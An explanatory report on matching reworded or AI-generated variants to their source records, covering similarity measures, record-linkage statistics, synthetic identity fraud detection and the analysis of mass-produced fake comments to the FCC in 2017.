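# Tracing AI-generated variants back to their source records

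## Variants, source records and the tools that match them

A variant is a reworded, translated or otherwise altered version of an original item, made by a person or a program. The original, called the source record, may be a document, a test question, a person's identity or a patient's file. Tracing a variant means finding its source record. A source record and all the variants that descend from it form a family. Copyists and plagiarists produced variants long before computers did, and statisticians have worked since the 1950s on record linkage, which means deciding which database entries refer to the same person or thing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce thousands of variants from one record and one instruction. These variants can share the record's content but few of its words, and many tools for finding copies compare words,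 so they can miss them.

A source record might be a single sentence, "The clinic opened on 4 May 1998 and treated 12,000 patients in its first year." A light edit might only change "treated" to "saw". A paraphrase might read, "Within a year of its launch in spring 1998, the medical centre had cared for twelve thousand people." A German translation reads, "Die Klinik wurde am 4. Mai 1998 eröffnet und behandelte im ersten Jahr 12.000 Patienten."

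| Variant | Words kept (of 15) | Order | Facts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 14 | same | all | same |
| Paraphrase | 5 ("the", "in", "its", "year", "1998") | rearranged | year and patient count; the exact day is gone | nearly the same |
| Translation | 3, all of them numbers | patient count moves to the end | all | same |

The translation keeps everything a reader would care about, but a word-matching program could use almost none of it. Paraphrases can share even fewer words with their source. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language that carry the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. Its example pair, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", has no word in common. Two sentences can also share almost every word and mean opposite things,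 as when "not" is removed from "Do not postpone what you seek to do".

### Who wrote it, and from what

Someone with a suspicious text can ask whether a machine wrote it, which model wrote it, and which source record the writer worked from. This report covers only the last question. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, though people often confuse them. For example, a student can make a variant by rewriting an encyclopedia entry by hand, and a model can write a birthday poem that has no particular source record.

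The research literature also separates these questions. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), uses "model sourcing" for attributing a text to a human or a specific model, and covers the data behind a text under separate headings. One of these, training data sourcing, means identifying which training examples made a model's output more probable, which is different from finding a text's source record. The survey's approach to this requires access to the model, whereas matching a variant to its record requires only the two texts.

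*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a test collection for detectors of machine text, shows how little such detectors help with the search for a source record. It contains human originals, machine-written texts, human paraphrases of the originals, machine paraphrases of the originals, and machine texts that a machine has paraphrased again. A human paraphrase and a machine paraphrase of one original have the same source record, but a detector should label only the second as machine-written. Even a perfect detector would therefore not identify whose work was taken. Zha and colleagues tested eleven detectors and found that they coped with reworded machine text but failed on human text that a machine had reworded, which is the case where somebody is passing off another person's work.

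### Descent and equivalence

Suppose a search finds a sentence very similar to the clinic record. The sentence may descend from the record, or a journalist may have written it after calling the clinic in 1999, without ever seeing the record. The journalist's sentence would be a semantic duplicate, an item with equivalent content in different words, but it would not be a variant. A similarity score cannot distinguish these cases because it compares only the texts, not how they were produced. The score is also symmetrical, so it cannot show whether the record or the paraphrase came first.

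Copyright law recognizes that two texts can be identical without either being copied. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court gave the example of two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems, both of which count as original. In the case itself, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's telephone directory were identical to listings in Rural's. Independent directories of the same towns would share many real residents, so these matches alone were weak evidence of copying. But four of the identical listings were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying, and Feist could not have found those people by surveying residents.

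Scholars of old manuscripts reason in the same way. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (2022) describes the "common errors" methods that philologists have used since the 19th century to infer which surviving copies are related. They look for alterations that the copies share and draw the result as a family tree. The same odd mistake in two copies is better evidence of a common ancestor than a shared correct reading, which could have reached the scribes by many routes. If the clinic's record had misstated the opening day, a text that repeated the wrong day would very probably be related to it. The text need not derive from the record, since both could derive from an older document, like the hypothetical copies that philologists include in their trees.

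Unfortunately, a thorough paraphrase tends to remove this kind of evidence, as it did with the exact day in the example above. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. Someone clearing leaked test questions out of a model's training data can arguably settle for equivalence, because practice on an equivalent question may help the model no matter who wrote it. An accusation of plagiarism or fraud requires evidence of descent, so a high score is only a reason to look for planted entries, shared mistakes, dates or other signs of copying.

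### Candidate retrieval and verification

Comparing a variant with every record to find its source soon becomes impractical because there are too many pairs. Checking 1,000 test questions against 100 million documents takes 100 billion comparisons, and checking those documents against each other takes about 5 quadrillion.

Nearly every system therefore works in two steps. Candidate retrieval, which specialists in record linkage call blocking, quickly narrows all possible pairs to a short list. Verification then examines each remaining pair with a slower, more exact test. The simplest retrieval rule in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of record linkage, puts two people's entries in the same block only if they agree on chosen fields, such as gender and year of birth. For text, a common method is to compute short fingerprints (MinHash signatures) and retrieve documents whose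 fingerprints partly match. Verification may add up weights for each field on which two entries agree, compute an exact similarity, or ask a language model to judge the pair.

Retrieving likely matches before a large language model judges them reduces the cost. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) built a record-matching system at the retailer Walmart. Their paper, *Entity Resolution in Practice*, puts the cost of a large language model's verdicts at about $450 per million pairs. At that rate, judging all 100 billion pairs would cost $45 million. If retrieval first narrows the list to the twenty most likely documents for each question, 20,000 pairs remain and the cost falls to $9. Pavani and colleagues reduced the price further by using the large model's labels to train a small model, which costs $12 per million pairs.

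The saving comes with missed matches, because adjusting the verifier cannot recover a pair that retrieval passed over. In the Walmart tests, a single search index on a music database of about 194,000 entries missed 67 true pairs, a recall of 97.7%, and pooling several differently built indexes recovered only 11 of them. The team retrieved records using embeddings and found that this could miss matches when a name contained a scanning error ("Heuslein" for "Hauslein"), or even when two records had the same identification number but the rest of their text differed. It therefore advises retrieving in several dissimilar ways and merging the lists.

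### How programs score a pair

The simplest test is n-gram overlap, which matches two texts when they share a run of n consecutive words, tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or characters. The clinic record and its light edit share a run of eight words, up to "1998 and", so a rule with n = 8 finds the pair. A rule with n = 13 misses it, even though only one word has changed, because the sentence has fifteen words and every run of thirteen includes the altered verb. Long runs are popular because they seldom match by accident, but they are easy to break. A rewriter who replaces every thirteenth word, under 8% of the text, leaves no run of thirteen intact. A translation leaves none either, apart from untranslated names and code. For this reason, the English documents used for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of training text machine-translated into 36 languages, were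 searched for test questions before translation.

Jaccard similarity gives a degree of overlap in place of a yes or no. It is the number of elements that two sets share, divided by the number of elements in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the elements are words, the clinic record and its light edit share 14 out of 16, which gives a score of 0.875. The paraphrase scores 5 out of 28, or 0.18, and the translation 3 out of 27, or 0.11. Replacing "treated" with "refused" in the record also gives 0.875, even though the clinic has now turned 12,000 patients away, because the score depends on how many words differ and not on how the change affects the meaning. In practice the elements are usually short runs of words, which preserve some of the order. With runs of three words, the light edit drops to 0.625 and the paraphrase to zero.

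In its *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Reflection Team (2026) describes using Jaccard similarity to filter the training tasks for Beam, a large open model. The team cut each task into overlapping runs of seven characters, used fingerprints to find candidate matches, and then computed their exact Jaccard similarity. It discarded any task that scored 0.95 or more against another training task, or 0.80 or more against one from a test. The team notes that paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside much longer documents can all score low.

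Jaccard similarity understates the overlap between a short question and a long document, and containment corrects for this. If a question contains 40 distinct runs and a web page that reproduces it in full contains 5,000, their Jaccard similarity is 40 divided by 5,000, or 0.008, even for a perfect copy. Containment divides by the question's runs alone, which gives 40 out of 40. For Beam's main training corpus, the team used containment and removed any document that held at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token runs. Containment does not help detect rewording, and *INFUSER* (2026), which reports a check of both kinds on another set of training data, describes 13-word runs as "deliberately insensitive" to paraphrases and summaries.

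Embeddings are the usual answer to rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. If one treats each list as an arrow in space, cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The clinic record and its paraphrase should score high, and so should the translation if the network has learned both languages.

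Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, checked the 216,938 written instructions in their library for AI agents for duplicates. Comparing runs of five words, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, put 11.5% of the items in near-duplicate groups, but this method misses paraphrases. They then tried seven embedding models, all with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. The models flagged between 49% and 93% of the items, and when the researchers read the high-scoring pairs, they found different instructions on related topics. A cosine of 0.9 evidently has no fixed meaning from one model to the next, so anyone who uses embeddings has to set the threshold for each model, using pairs whose relationship is already known.

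The wording of the prompt given to the rewriting model also affects how similar a variant is to its source. Zha and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase human texts, and separately had it write texts under prompts that asked for semantic equivalence. Within a single embedding model, the paraphrases were at a cosine distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.068 from the human originals, and the "equivalent" texts were at 0.195. A similarity threshold of 0.9 would accept a typical paraphrase but reject a typical "equivalent" text, though both prompts asked the model to keep the meaning.

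### Counting errors

Two measures describe how well a search went. Recall is the share of true matches that it found, and precision is the share of its reported matches that are true. A tool can buy either at the expense of the other by loosening or tightening its threshold, so researchers often quote F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a good F1 by reporting every pair as a match. The false positive rate is the share of all unrelated pairs that the tool wrongly reports as matches.

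Because that denominator is so large, a tool can have a tiny false positive rate and still report mostly false matches. With the same 1,000 test questions and 100 million documents, there are 100 billion pairs, so a tool that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million reports 100,000 false matches. If 500 of the questions each have one variant in the documents and the tool finds 400 of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 0.4% (400 out of 100,400). Anyone who checks the results by hand will read about 250 false matches for each real one. Raising precision to 80% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of one in a billion.

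Real collections are larger. The Reflection Team still had 97 billion web documents after deleting exact copies, and the same tool run against all of them would return some 97 million false matches for the same thousand questions. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) gives the general reason. As a database grows, true matches increase roughly in line with the number of records, while unrelated pairs increase with its square, so the false positive rate keeps falling even as errors make up more of the output. Retrieval limits the number of false matches, since a list of twenty candidates per question can produce at most 20,000. But the pairs on that list are the easiest in the collection to mistake for matches, and a verifier that errs once in a million on random pairs will err far more often on them.

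Small tests can make matching tools look more precise than they are. Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, studied a system that decides which US patents belong to the same inventor. In one experiment, they took an algorithm with a known precision of 52% over a whole dataset and estimated its precision in the usual way, on a small sample of inventors whose patents were correctly sorted. The estimates were usually close to 100% and never below 80%. A small sample seldom includes two inventors with similar names, so the algorithm had few chances to confuse them. Binette and colleagues propose a correction that reweights the same data according to how it was sampled, which brought the estimates close to the true figure.

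The mix of pairs in a test also affects the score. *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching* (2022) reports tests of leading matchers on sets with between three and a hundred unrelated pairs for each true match. A hundred is realistic for the output of a retrieval step. F1 fell steadily on every benchmark as the proportion of unrelated pairs grew, dropping as low as 14.52% on one. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many unrelated pairs the test included for each true match.

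### From pairs to families

Verification yields pairs of records, but a family may have thousands of members. The standard way to build families from these pairs is to treat each record as a point, draw a line between the two records in each accepted pair, and call every connected group a family. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) does this for multilingual web text, then keeps only one document from each group.

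Linking records through intermediate versions is useful when someone has rewritten a text repeatedly. When Zha and colleagues had a model paraphrase human texts ten times in succession, the distance from the originals grew in small steps, from 0.085 in the early rounds to 0.134. A late version may be too far from its source to match directly but still connect to it through the versions in between. Linking this way also lets errors spread. *TransClean* (2025) points out that a set of accepted pairs implies a match between any two records in a connected group, including records that no program compared.

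Pavani and colleagues use restaurants to show how one ambiguous record can merge two distinct entities. One record lists a Sakura Sushi in Portland with its address and telephone number, another lists a Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and a third gives only the name. The third record contradicts neither of the others, so a matcher links it to both, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88, and treats the two restaurants as one. The number of false pairs created by such a merger is the product of the two family sizes. If two families have 1,000 members each and the tool has grouped both perfectly, one wrong link between them adds a million false pairs to 999,000 correct ones, and precision drops from 100% to about 50%.

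In the Walmart tests, merging all connected records raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a small set of bibliographic references, where the more cautious starting method had split true families. On five million records, it cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. The team concludes that the procedure is safe when the pairs have a precision above 0.9, but its own results on geographical names cast doubt on this rule. Precision fell from 0.994 to 0.720 because the procedure merged distinct places with similar names. As a remedy, the system directly compares up to three typical records from each group before merging them, and a single clear mismatch blocks the merger. With this check, F1 on the geographical names rose from 0.889 to 0.972. Where the matcher was poor, as on the music database, the result was still worse than with no merging.

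*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) uses the shape of the network to decide which matches to keep. If a single line connects two dense clusters, they probably represent two different people linked by mistake, so the method cuts the line. It may keep a middling match inside a dense cluster because the neighbouring matches support it. The method found many more true matches than simply joining everything above a threshold, with slightly better precision.

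A single bridge between two clusters can also be genuine. Medieval scribes sometimes copied part of a text from one manuscript and part from another. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013), which treats the reconstruction of copying histories as a computing problem, notes that such a manuscript has several parents, so the diagram is no longer a tree. Similarly, when a language model blends two source records into one new text, that text belongs to both families. In the network of matches, it looks exactly like the nameless sushi bar. A program that must put every record into only one family will either merge the two families or cut the blended text off from one of its sources.

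## Synthetic identities in credit and benefit fraud

A synthetic identity is a record that someone has deliberately blended from several sources to describe a person who does not exist, using some details that belong to real people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives the example of a man's licence number combined with a woman's bank account number and a child's Social Security number, which American lenders and benefit offices use to tell people apart. That identity has three source records, one for each person whose details it uses.

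The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* defines synthetic identity fraud as using "a combination of personally identifiable information (PII) to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. Twelve fraud experts worked on the definition in 2020 and 2021 because banks were classifying the same frauds differently. They separated primary elements (name, date of birth, Social Security number), which together usually identify one person, from supplemental elements such as an address, telephone number or email, which support an identity but cannot establish it. Some people use synthetic identities to borrow money and never repay it. Others use them to hide a bad credit history or to get a job or a flat, and may intend to pay every bill.

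Many of these identities can share one real element because real elements are scarce, while details such as names are easy to invent. A Social Security number whose owner won't notice its misuse is hard to find, and according to the Boston Fed, fraudsters favour children's numbers because years may pass before anyone checks them. One such number can serve several invented adults. Telephone numbers and postal addresses cost money, so a fraud ring has reason to reuse them too.

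Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes an extreme case of reuse. Seven Latvians arrested in October 2025 ran about 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the numbers, which customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts. That is roughly 1,200 accounts per card, or fewer if the group replaced its cards over time. Most of these accounts were probably not synthetic identities in the Federal Reserve's sense, but they show that a very large family can be built from few real elements.

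### Match weights

The standard method for deciding whether two records describe one person comes from two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It compares the records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when the records match. The second, u, is the probability that it agrees when they do not. People mistype, marry and move, so m is below 1, and strangers share surnames and birthdays, so u is above 0. Each field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

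agreement: log2(m / u)

disagreement: log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Suppose surnames agree in 95% of record pairs that belong to the same person (m = 0.95) and in 1% of pairs that belong to different people (u = 0.01). Agreement is then 95 times as likely for the same person, so it adds log2(95), or about +6.6, to the match weight. Disagreement adds log2(0.05/0.99), or about −4.3. Each additional unit of weight doubles the odds of a match, and each unit subtracted halves them. The table gives illustrative values for four fields.

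| Field | m | u | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.3 | −5.6 |
| Telephone | 0.60 | 0.00001 | +15.9 | −1.3 |
| Social Security number | 0.95 | 0.000001 | +19.9 | −4.3 |

A changed telephone number lowers a pair's score very little, since people often change numbers. Data in Government (2022), a UK government blog, similarly says that a shared date of birth is much better evidence than a shared gender. With m = 0.98 and u = 0.5, agreement on gender would add only +1.0. The weights can also depend on the value itself. Fellegi and Sunter give a rare surname more weight than a common one, so if one person in 100,000 has the name, agreement on it adds +16.5. A missing value leaves the score unchanged.

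The method compares the total with two thresholds. A pair above the upper threshold is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and a pair in between is a possible link, which a person reviews. Fellegi and Sunter set the thresholds from the rates of false links and missed matches that the user will tolerate, and they proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for review.

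The thresholds have to be high because true matches are rare. If two lists each contain the same 100,000 people, there are 10 billion pairs and only one in 100,000 is a match. A pair then has even odds of being a match at a score of about +16.6. The probability reaches 99% at about +23 and is less than 1% below +10. The following examples apply those two thresholds to typical pairs.

| Pair | Surname | Birth date | Telephone | SSN | Total | Decision |
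|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer with a new telephone | +6.6 | +13.3 | −1.3 | +19.9 | +38.5 | link |
| The same, with the Social Security number mistyped | +6.6 | +13.3 | −1.3 | −4.3 | +14.3 | possible link |
| Two strangers with one surname | +6.6 | −5.6 | −1.3 | −4.3 | −4.6 | non-link |
| Two invented people on one child's number | −4.3 | −5.6 | −1.3 | +19.9 | +8.7 | non-link |

Of these pairs, a fraud investigator wants to see the last, but the method gives it about a 0.4% probability of being a match.

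### Finding m and u without labelled pairs

People who link records seldom have a large set of pairs already known to match or not match. Fellegi and Sunter offer two methods that work without one. The first uses outside knowledge, such as how common each surname is and how often clerks misreport names. The second uses only the two files and relies on matched records agreeing on several fields at once.

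With the values above, strangers would agree on both surname and date of birth in about 10,000 of the 10 billion pairs. The total number of pairs agreeing on both would be about 103,000, and the excess must come from real matches. With three fields, one can count how often each field agrees, how often each two agree together, and how often all three do. Fellegi and Sunter use these seven counts to solve for seven unknowns, which are the number of matches and an m and a u for each field.

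Current software generally estimates m and u by expectation maximisation. The program starts from rough values of m and u and computes each pair's probability of being a match. It then recomputes m as the rate of agreement among the pairs, weighting each pair by that probability, and recomputes u the same way using the probability of not being a match. It repeats these steps until the values settle.

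Both approaches assume that the fields are independent once it is known whether two records match. An error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely, and different people who share a name must not be more likely to share an address. The second condition is plainly untrue of relatives, for example. Fellegi and Sunter thought the method would tolerate such departures if the files held enough identifying information.

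### Blocking and Splink

Making 10 billion comparisons was impractical in 1969, so Fellegi and Sunter proposed blocking on Soundex, a code that is the same for similar-sounding surnames such as Smith and Smyth. The program then compares only records that share a code. They showed that this increases missed matches but reduces false links, because some false links would have come from the skipped pairs.

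In a file of one million people spread evenly over 25,000 dates of birth, blocking on date of birth cuts the number of pairs to compare from about 500 billion to about 20 million. Scoring those pairs takes little computation, because the program only looks up each field's weight in a short table and adds the weights for each pair.

Splink, a free Python package from the UK Ministry of Justice, works in this way. Linacre (2023), in *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink*, dates the project to 2019, when the ministry wanted to link prison, probation and court records and share the results with researchers. Linacre, Lindsay and colleagues, in *Splink*, explain that existing programs did not meet their needs, so they built on FastLink, an R package that estimates the Fellegi-Sunter model by expectation maximisation. The ministry also uses Splink in its own systems. According to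 the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, Splink gives each pair of records a probability, and any pair above a set threshold counts as one person and receives a shared identifier. This method uses a single threshold with no middle band. Fellegi and Sunter allow users to omit the middle band if they accept higher error rates. The Ministry of Justice (2026) considers a single run fairly easy, but finds it harder to repeat the job every week across several datasets while keeping the results open to audit.

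### When the errors are deliberate

Fellegi and Sunter describe errors of reporting, coding, transcribing and keypunching, which are accidental and affect fields more or less independently. Someone who builds five identities on one child's identification number changes the name, birth date and address together each time. The Fellegi-Sunter model counts these three disagreements as independent evidence that the records are unrelated, although they have a single cause.

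Estimating m from the data makes this worse. Nearly all the true matches in a bank's files come from honest customers, whose surnames and birthdays rarely change, so the estimated m for those fields is high and disagreement carries a heavy penalty. But two identities from the same fabricator share a surname about as often as two strangers do. Then m equals u, and disagreement should add log2(1), which is zero. With that correction for surname, birth date and telephone, the pair in the last row of the table scores +19.9 instead of +8.7 and goes to a reviewer. The formula itself is sound, but it has to be used with values of m that describe common fabrication, and estimating them would require a collection of solved cases.

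Fellegi and Sunter also assume, when calculating their weights, that two records will almost never agree on the same wrong entry. This assumption fails in a synthetic family, where every member repeats the error of attaching a child's number to an adult. Philologists use the same kind of evidence when they group manuscripts by shared mistakes. A number that appears under five names is much more suspicious than one that appears five times under one name, but the Fellegi-Sunter score ranks the second case higher.

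Blocking on surnames also separates variants of the same source record, because each has a different surname. Investigators can block on the Social Security number, telephone number and address as well, and list every value that occurs with several names. These lists need careful review, because couples share a telephone, students share an address, and a clerk can type one customer's number into another's file.

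A bigger obstacle is that each lender may hold only one variant of a given source record. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?*, an undated article that cites figures for 2025, notes that automation lets criminals apply to many institutions at once. A bank that sees an identity number only once has nothing to link it to. In a 2020 press release, the Federal Reserve recommended that organisations share information with others in the payments industry, which seems more useful for this problem than a better matching algorithm.

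### Language models as matchers

In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023) tested whether a general-purpose model could replace a specially trained matcher. They gave models pairs of records as plain text and asked whether both described the same thing. The records came from six public datasets, four of product listings and two of bibliographic entries, with about 1,250 test pairs in each. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4, which saw no examples, with Ditto, a matcher built on a smaller language model and trained on thousands of pairs from the dataset being tested.

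| Dataset | Content | GPT-4, F1 (%) | Ditto, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDC Products | products | 89.6 | 84.9 |
| Abt-Buy | products | 95.8 | 91.3 |
| Walmart-Amazon | products | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| Amazon-Google | software | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| DBLP-Scholar | publications | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| DBLP-ACM | publications | 98.4 | 99.0 |

GPT-4's figures are the best of ten prompts on each test set, so they slightly overstate its performance. Its advantage is clearer on unfamiliar material. When Peeters and colleagues trained Ditto on one of the other datasets and ran it on WDC Products, its F1 fell from 84.9% to between 29% and 49%. Any fraud matcher will constantly encounter identities that were not in its training data, so this drop matters more than a few points on a familiar test.

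The wording of the question made a surprising difference to some models' scores. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, averaged 33.7% when the prompt asked whether two descriptions "match" and 85.4% when it asked whether they refer to the same real-world product or publication. GPT-4 scored between 81% and 90% under all ten prompts.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of matching people than datasets of products and publications are. It contains 755,540 labelled pairs of people, companies, ships and official positions from 293 sanctions lists, registers and similar sources. The matcher that OpenSanctions had been using, a statistical formula over 18 features such as name similarity, reached an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o reached 99.0%, and an open model small enough to run on a company's own computers reached 98.2%, which should interest banks that cannot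 send customer records elsewhere.

The gap is larger than those scores suggest. About 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0%. The old formula wrongly accepted about 62% of the non-matching pairs, while GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4%. OpenSanctions had deliberately set the formula's threshold low because it preferred extra work for its analysts to missing a name. The formula gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of men on a Pakistani list who shared a name but had different identity numbers and fathers' names.

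These results cover only verification, because an index had already selected pairs with similar names, identifiers or other details. Smith and colleagues also exclude deliberate evasion from their test.

Their prompt tells the model to look for contradictions, treat missing fields as normal, and answer "match" unless it finds a conflict, so a high score here may not carry over to synthetic identities. Two invented people who share a Social Security number conflict in almost every other field, so the model should call them different people. That answer is correct, but it leaves the family undiscovered. An investigator could ask a model whether two applications look like the work of one fabricator, but these F1 scores don't measure how well it would do that.

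### What officials report about AI-made identities

Official bodies agree that criminals now use generative AI for synthetic identity fraud. In *What Is Real?*, the Federal Reserve says they use it to combine real Social Security numbers or addresses with invented details, to produce licences and utility bills that support these identities, and to pass the facial checks banks run when someone opens an account. Europol adds that fraudsters exploit online banks that sign up customers quickly, which puts pressure on the banks' identity checks.

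The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks about AI-made images, video and documents in 2024 (FinCEN, 2024). Its alert of 24 July 2026 concerns fraud against federal student aid, a programme that awards more than $120 billion. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026), fraud rings enrol "ghost students" under stolen or fabricated identities and collect the aid. Some allegedly use AI to generate the identities and complete the coursework.

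None of these bodies says how many AI-made identities there are. The available figures come from fraud-prevention companies and differ widely. The Boston Fed cites FiVerity's estimate that losses from synthetic identities passed $35 billion in 2023. CFO Dive reports a projection by Mitek and Datos Insights of just over $3.1 billion for 2026, which covers only unsecured credit in the United States. Neither figure separates AI-made identities from the rest, and because firms don't have to use the Federal Reserve's definition, two firms may be counting different things.

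Generative AI probably hinders tracing mainly by making invented details easy to vary. A forger working by hand has reason to reuse an employer, a photograph or the layout of an electricity bill, and each reuse connects two identities. A model can produce a new one every time with almost no effort. The identities then share only what the fraud ring cannot generate, chiefly the stolen number and the places where the money arrives.

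Most of banks' newer defences can show that an applicant is fake, but they don't connect the applicant to the other members of the family or to the child whose number it uses. Some rely on the applicant's history, because synthetic identities lack the old email addresses, utility bills and fishing licences that real people accumulate, according to the Boston Fed. Others look for signs of generation in a document's pixels or metadata. These checks may also become less reliable, since generative AI can invent records of an applicant's parents, according to the same article.

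No public test appears to measure how well any linker, whether statistical or a language model, recovers a family of synthetic identities. Banks and agencies hold the solved cases and have good reasons not to publish them. A researcher could instead invent a population, build synthetic families from some of its members, and mix them with ordinary records that contain typical typing errors. The researcher could then count how many families each method finds and how many honest households it flags.

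## Mass-produced comments to the US Federal Communications Commission

Unlike banks' solved fraud cases, the comments US agencies receive on proposed rules are public, so outsiders can search them for families of variants. The best-documented search covers comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. In 2017 the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, a record, and repealed the rules that December.

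People began complaining of impersonation almost at once. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes a woman in Oregon who found a comment under the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before its date. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) reports two surveys of people named on the comments. The *Wall Street Journal* contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they had posted nothing. Startup Policy Lab wrote to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who answered, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied writing their comment, compared with 4% of the supposed opponents.

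The second survey probably gave too favorable a picture of the opponents of repeal. BuzzFeed News linked nearly eight million identical comments on their side to a website that generates throwaway email addresses, and a survey sent to such an address is unlikely to be read.

### Who paid for the comments

The New York Attorney General's office published its report in May 2021, after investigating for about four years. Arbel (2021) summarised the findings for the Associated Press in *New York Attorney General*. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and almost all of them came from three sources.

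| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Broadband for America | over 8.5 million | repeal the rules | real people, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old college student | over 7.7 million | keep the rules | false names |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | keep the rules | false names, many with foreign addresses |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell consumers' contact details. They were supposed to recruit willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up the responses. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies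 had direct knowledge of the fraud. Six firms in the supply chain have since agreed to pay just over $5 million. Insurance Journal (2023) describes the settlements with the last three.

Investigators with subpoenas could read contracts and internal documents, but an outsider working only from the published comments had already found a large part of the industry's campaign in 2017.

### How Jeff Kao found a hidden template

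Jeff Kao, a data scientist, described the method in an article for HackerNoon (2017). It has four steps.

Kao first removed exact copies. A hash function turns each text into a short code, and identical texts get identical codes, so a program can count copies without comparing every pair. This reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. Many of these differed from another text by only a few characters or a signature.

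In the second step, Kao turned each comment into a vector by averaging ready-made embeddings of its words. The average is a crude summary of a text because it ignores word order, but it suits this problem. Synonyms have similar embeddings, so replacing one with another barely changes the average.

Third, Kao grouped comments with similar vectors. A first pass with very strict settings picked out the obvious clusters and left about two million texts ungrouped. A second, looser pass found clusters in a sample of 100,000 of these, and the program then assigned each remaining text to one of those clusters or to none. Kao ended up with nearly 150 clusters, and fewer than 800,000 comments that belonged to no cluster and had no duplicate. The Sunlight Foundation had used a similar approach on the FCC's 2014 consultation. For *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014),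 its analysts looked for unusually tight clusters, then read them to confirm that they shared stock phrases.

Kao's last step was also to read the comments, and this exposed the fraud. Most clusters were repetitive form letters, but in the largest pro-repeal cluster nearly every comment was different, while the tone and argument hardly varied. Kao wrote a regular expression, a search pattern that lists the permitted words at each position, and found that 1.3 million comments matched one template. Quartz reports that Kao also found about 100,000 templated comments against repeal.

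### Why a template multiplies and still shows

An invented template with five slots, each with three options, shows how this works. Every row below is one finished comment.

| Fixed | Slot 1 | Fixed | Slot 2 | Fixed | Slot 3 | Fixed | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | urge | the FCC to | scrap | the | 2015 | internet rules, which | hurt | startups |
| I | ask | the FCC to | undo | the | Obama | internet rules, which | punish | families |
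| I | want | the FCC to | repeal | the | current | internet rules, which | burden | farmers |

Any option can go with any other, so the template yields 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different comments, and each new slot triples the number. Thirteen slots would yield about 1.6 million, enough for the whole family that Kao found. One sentence of the real template had eight slots, and with three options in each it could produce 6,561 versions. Two such sentences could produce 43 million combinations, nearly twice the number of comments the FCC received.

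Word matching works poorly here. The first two rows share no run longer than three words, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.41 on single words and 0.10 on three-word runs, far below the usual threshold of about 0.8. Kao found that clustering by meaning caught the family, which ordinary string matching would have had trouble doing. Side by side, though, the comments show a clear pattern. The fixed words appear in the same order every time and each slot contains only three different entries, which would almost never happen if people were writing independently.

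BuzzFeed News found many comments that called President Obama's order "a exploitation of the open Internet". Presumably the comments' template had a fixed "a" before a slot whose other options began with consonants. Like the mistakes that scribes copied from one another, this shared error points to a common source.

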